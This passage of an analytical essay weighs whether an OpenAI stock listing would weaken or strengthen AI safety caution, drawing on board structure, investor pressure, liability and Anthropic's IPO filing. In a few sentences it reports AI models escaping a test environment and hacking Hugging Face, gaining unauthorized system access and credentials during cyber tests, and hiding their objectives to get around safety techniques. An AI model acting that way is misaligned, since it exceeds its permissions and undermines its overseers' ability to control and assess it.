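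The Foundation could in theory do the same again, but Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) called this extremely unlikely because Altman now had a much tighter hold on the nonprofit's board. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" and said there was no evidence it had ever imposed its values on the business.

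Kolter's testimony is the best reply to Weissman. He said that the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had caused other delays, and that nobody had pushed back. This shows that the committee does more than approve whatever it receives. But Kolter is describing his own committee, and the published testimony does not give the length or cost of the delays. A week's delay to a minor model would be weak evidence that the committee would block a product worth billions.

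The people who hold these powers also have divided loyalties. In early September, nine of the Foundation's ten directors sat on the company's board too. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten have commercial ties to OpenAI or its market, including the heads of companies that buy OpenAI's products. OpenAI can still call such directors independent, because the California agreement lets the company's board decide who qualifies. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that so much overlap makes it hard for directors not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits".

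Later that month Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board. He is only a nonvoting observer on the company's board, so his appointment meets Delaware's condition that, within a year of the restructuring, at least two Foundation directors not be directors of the company. California's slightly different wording calls for "at least one current" director besides Kolter to serve only on the Foundation's board. On a strict reading, that means someone who was already a director in October 2025, which Christiano was not.

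The Foundation may also lack the staff to use its powers well. In September, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any employees were assigned to oversee the company, and the Foundation had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety. It is unclear whether the safety committee knew of the security failures that preceded the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face.

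A listing would make some uses of these powers easier to see. OpenAI would have to report the removal of a director, but it might not have to tell investors that the safety committee had delayed a model unless the delay was important enough to affect the company's results.

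## Whether public shareholders would make OpenAI less careful

The Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, so public shareholders could not vote out a board that held back a dangerous model. They could still influence the board through the share price, which determines what staff shares are worth and how cheaply OpenAI can raise money. Critics fear this pressure would push the company to take more risks. Others expect a listing to make it more careful, or at least more open, because it would have to disclose more and shareholders could sue it for hiding problems.

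### Why a listing might weaken caution

Most of the recent argument has been about Anthropic, because it listed first. McQue (2026) reported in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* that critics expect the listing to test the company's commitment to put safety ahead of commercial success. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that they worry public investors will push the company to build better models than its competitors. Altman made a similar point in September, when he gave safety as a reason not to list OpenAI in 2026.

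Quarterly reports could increase the pressure to release models quickly. Suppose investors expect $13 billion of revenue in a quarter, including $3 billion from a new model due to go on sale on the first day. If the company spends six more weeks testing the model, revenue for the quarter falls about $1.4 billion, or nearly 11%, below expectations. The delay hardly matters over five years, but executives have to explain the bad quarter within weeks. The SEC's proposal for half-yearly reports would reduce this effect, because more delays would begin and end within one reporting period.

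A share price would also make the cost of pausing AI development public. The essay *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* contrasts Anthropic's IPO filing in June with a paper that the company's own institute published the same week, which recommended keeping the option to pause frontier development. The essay argues that investors who pay a trillion dollars for a developer are assuming that progress never stops.

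A delay by itself would cost less than this suggests. If investors want a return of 12% a year, pushing all future profits back by six weeks lowers a company's value by about 1.3%, or $13 billion at a valuation of $1 trillion. If the company permanently lost 5% of its revenue because customers left for a rival's better model, it might lose $50 billion in value. But a private company would lose the same customers, so this loss comes mainly from competition, though a public company's share price would reflect it every day.

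OpenAI already pays employees partly in shares, so they gain from its growth whether or not it lists. After an IPO, though, a safety researcher who argued for a delay could watch the share price, and colleagues' wealth, fall on the news. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a clash at Anthropic involving "IPO hopefuls" and effective altruists, members of a charitable movement that has long worried about AI. But an IPO would also make it easier for some employees to object, because those who have sold their shares have less to lose by resigning or speaking out than those whose savings are locked up in a private company.

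### Why it might strengthen caution

The argument for listing rests largely on legal liability. The State of AI argues that Anthropic used to have very little to lose by warning about existential risk, and that doing so even helped it stand out from its rivals. The same warnings carry legal liability when they appear in a prospectus.

Suppose a listed developer makes misleading statements to hide a serious security failure, and its shares fall from $100 to $80 when the truth comes out. People who bought shares between the statements and the fall can sue for roughly the $20 per share they overpaid. If they bought 100 million shares, the claim is about $2 billion. Investors in a private company can also sue over misleading statements, but there are fewer of them, and they may prefer to settle quietly with a company they hope to keep investing in.

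Disclosure protects investors much better than it protects everyone else. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote little about risks to the public and argues that AI needs a second kind of prospectus to cover them. Suppose an accident would do $10 billion of damage to outsiders, and the developer expected to pay $500 million of it. That payment would be only 0.05% of a $1 trillion valuation, so the developer's lawyers might decide that investors did not need to know about the risk. Audited accounts have a similar limit, since the auditor checks the company's finances and does not test its models.

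Wider ownership could also favor caution, because investors who own a little of every company lose money when one company damages the rest of the economy. For example, a release might raise a developer's shares by 10% but have a 1% chance of causing an accident that wipes out the developer and cuts the value of all other companies by 30%.

- An investor with $100 in the developer gains $8.90 on average.
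- An index investor with $2 in the developer and $98 in other companies gains about $0.18 on the first and loses about $0.29 on the second.

The index investor should therefore oppose the release. But that investor would have no vote on OpenAI's directors, and an index fund could not sell in protest. Wider ownership would give more people a reason to want caution but little power to demand it.

A listing would also make a developer less dependent on a few backers. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* mentions reduced reliance on Google and Amazon as a benefit for Anthropic. The argument applies strongly to OpenAI, because a long pause in training could hurt Amazon and Nvidia as both shareholders and suppliers. But a listing would not remove these backers. Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to chip and cloud companies alongside its own IPO.

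### What Anthropic told investors about safety

About 94 pages of Anthropic's roughly 300-page S-1 filing list risks, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). The company warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which could make it harder to measure whether they are aligned.

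Anthropic also warned that safety measures might slow its progress compared with competitors and affect revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The company added that its directors' duties to people other than shareholders might conflict with financial performance and affect the value of its shares.

Elsewhere in the prospectus, Anthropic gave the opposite warning. It said its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, Mills reports. Like other warnings in a prospectus, these passages are weak evidence of whether managers expect to be too careful or not careful enough. But the warning about revenue is useful to Anthropic, because shareholders who bought after reading it would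 find it hard to claim that the company had misled them if it later gave up sales for safety. OpenAI could protect itself with a similar warning.

The filing also disclosed that four Anthropic models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic reported no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to escape oversight.

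This is the kind of disclosure that supporters of listing hope for, but it is unclear how much of it the IPO caused. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Rolfes advised investors to check the S-1 for safety incidents, and noted that Anthropic already had risk reports while it was private. He also told them to watch whether stronger safeguards might slow releases. Investors who read about safety for that reason may well sell when the safeguards get stronger.

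Reporters found the warnings extraordinary, but Mowshowitz thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to look more like a normal company. Both reactions make sense. Most companies don't mention human extinction in an S-1, but Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%. If Mowshowitz is right, selling shares to the public had already changed how Anthropic talked about safety, though not necessarily what it did.

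### OpenAI's pauses while private

OpenAI paused some of its AI training twice in the second half of 2026. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026) that on 18 August the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does. OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access.

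OpenAI paused work on its best models in September, while it was trying to sell shares in its autumn funding round. A company that cared only about its share price would not have chosen that time to pause. The investors who later held back complained about OpenAI's finances and cash burn, and none is known to have complained about the pause.

But both pauses were short, and OpenAI made the second in response to a failure it could hardly ignore. The August pause was also narrow. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released on 28 August, which was during the pause if the pause started on the day it was announced. OpenAI was also private when its models hacked Hugging Face in July, so private ownership did not prevent serious failures.

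### Anthropic's delay after listing

On 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would start pretraining its next model, the first and longest stage of training, in January instead of November (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The aim was to improve the model's alignment and make its weights, the learned numbers that define it, harder to steal. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security work. Johnson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company may delay the model further if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

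Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, adding more than $100 billion to its valuation on a fully diluted count. Critics of listing had instead predicted that investors would punish a pause.

However, the price rise is poor evidence that shareholders reward a delay, because investors may already have known about it. Anthropic's October S-1 disclosed that it had put off pretraining a new model by more than a month to protect its weights, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reported at the time. If this was the same delay, Anthropic decided on it while still private, and the November announcement added only details.

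Other news could have moved the price. Rumors had spread the weekend before that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which some investors may have taken as a sign of how capable its models were. The shares were also joining a large-company index around that time, so funds may have been buying them anyway.

The delay also had no immediate cost that investors could see. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, points out that it leaves Anthropic's current products untouched. Any lost sales would therefore come months later. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called the essay a step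 in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take a slowdown of many years. Whether a company is public or private, it can accept a delay of six weeks much more easily than one of several years.

Still, the delay is some evidence of care. In October, Mowshowitz had concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did. A month later, the company confirmed that it was unilaterally delaying its next model, and said that no safety or security incident had forced it to.

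The encryption rumors turned out to have some basis, and the events behind them allow an unusually direct comparison between a listed developer and a private one. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in cryptography that helps protect the internet. Both had told the US government first, and both withheld their methods. Being publicly listed made no visible difference to how the companies handled their findings, but neither gave up an obvious source of revenue by withholding the methods.

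### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November, the day Anthropic priced its IPO, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, released a signed statement it had organized against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public".

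The statement's signers agree on little else. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long warned about AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development under the name Beff Jezos. That range makes it harder to dismiss the statement as one faction's view. But some signers have competing interests. Igor Babuschkin, for example, co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company.

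The release came "ahead of Anthropic's upcoming initial public offering", but most of the conduct it criticizes happened while Anthropic was private. The organizers cite the company's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute described the earlier policy as a promise to stop building models that Anthropic could not keep safe. If Anthropic, while still private, gave up that promise in order to keep pace with its rivals, then a company can evidently face commercial pressure to weaken its safety commitments without having public shareholders.

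In February, Anthropic also refused to give the Pentagon permission for every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then directed federal agencies to stop using its technology. Someone who blames listing could argue that Anthropic was probably already thinking about an IPO that month, but a company concerned only with attracting future shareholders would hardly have risked losing one of the world's largest customers.

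### Why the two kinds of company are hard to compare

Private investors want growth too. OpenAI's backers include funds that must eventually sell at a profit and SoftBank, which has borrowed heavily to buy its shares. They can also ask for faster releases privately, without outsiders knowing. OpenAI needs more money whether or not it lists, so it has to please either public or private investors.

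Competition affects both public and private companies. Anthropic had no public shareholders in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. Coxon told *The Wall Street Journal* that the company's safety work was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving, The State of AI reports. Amodei also warned that month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives".

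Comparing OpenAI's behavior before and after its IPO would also be unreliable, because a developer that expects to list in a year may already be trying to impress future shareholders. OpenAI has been preparing to list since at least January 2026, so its pauses don't show how it would behave if it intended to stay private.

Anthropic's experience may not carry over to OpenAI either. Anthropic's founders hold half of the general votes, and its shares had traded for less than three weeks by early December. Google and Meta have built frontier models as listed companies for years, but they earn most of their money from advertising, so a delayed model hurts their shareholders much less than it would hurt OpenAI's. Bernstein's finding that research became less novel after IPOs was based on patents and is not direct evidence about safety.

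### What would count as evidence

A listed developer could provide good evidence for either view, though most observations would still have more than one explanation:

| Observation | View it supports | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| A listed developer holds back a finished, profitable model, reports the lost sales and keeps waiting after its shares fall | Listing is compatible with caution | The model may have had commercial flaws |
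| A listed developer shortens its safety tests after a weak quarter, while private rivals keep theirs | Listing weakens caution | The tests may have become more efficient |
| OpenAI pauses less often after its IPO, although incidents are as common as before | Listing weakens caution | Better containment may make pauses unnecessary |
| A required filing reveals a serious incident that the developer had kept quiet | Listing improves disclosure | A leak may have been about to reveal it anyway |
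| Shareholders win a lawsuit over a hidden safety failure, and other developers then disclose more | Liability improves disclosure | New safety laws may have forced the change |

The first observation would be the most convincing, because the company would have to keep accepting a loss that everyone could see. Anthropic's delay does not yet meet that standard. It would come closer if Anthropic kept waiting past January while a rival released a better model and its own sales suffered.

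Internal records could be better evidence than any of these because they can show why executives made a decision. Board minutes would strongly support the critics if directors discussed the share price before approving a risky model, and would strongly undercut them if directors accepted a large loss on safety grounds. Companies rarely publish such records, but shareholder lawsuits can make them public, as Musk's lawsuit did with sworn testimony about OpenAI's safety committee.
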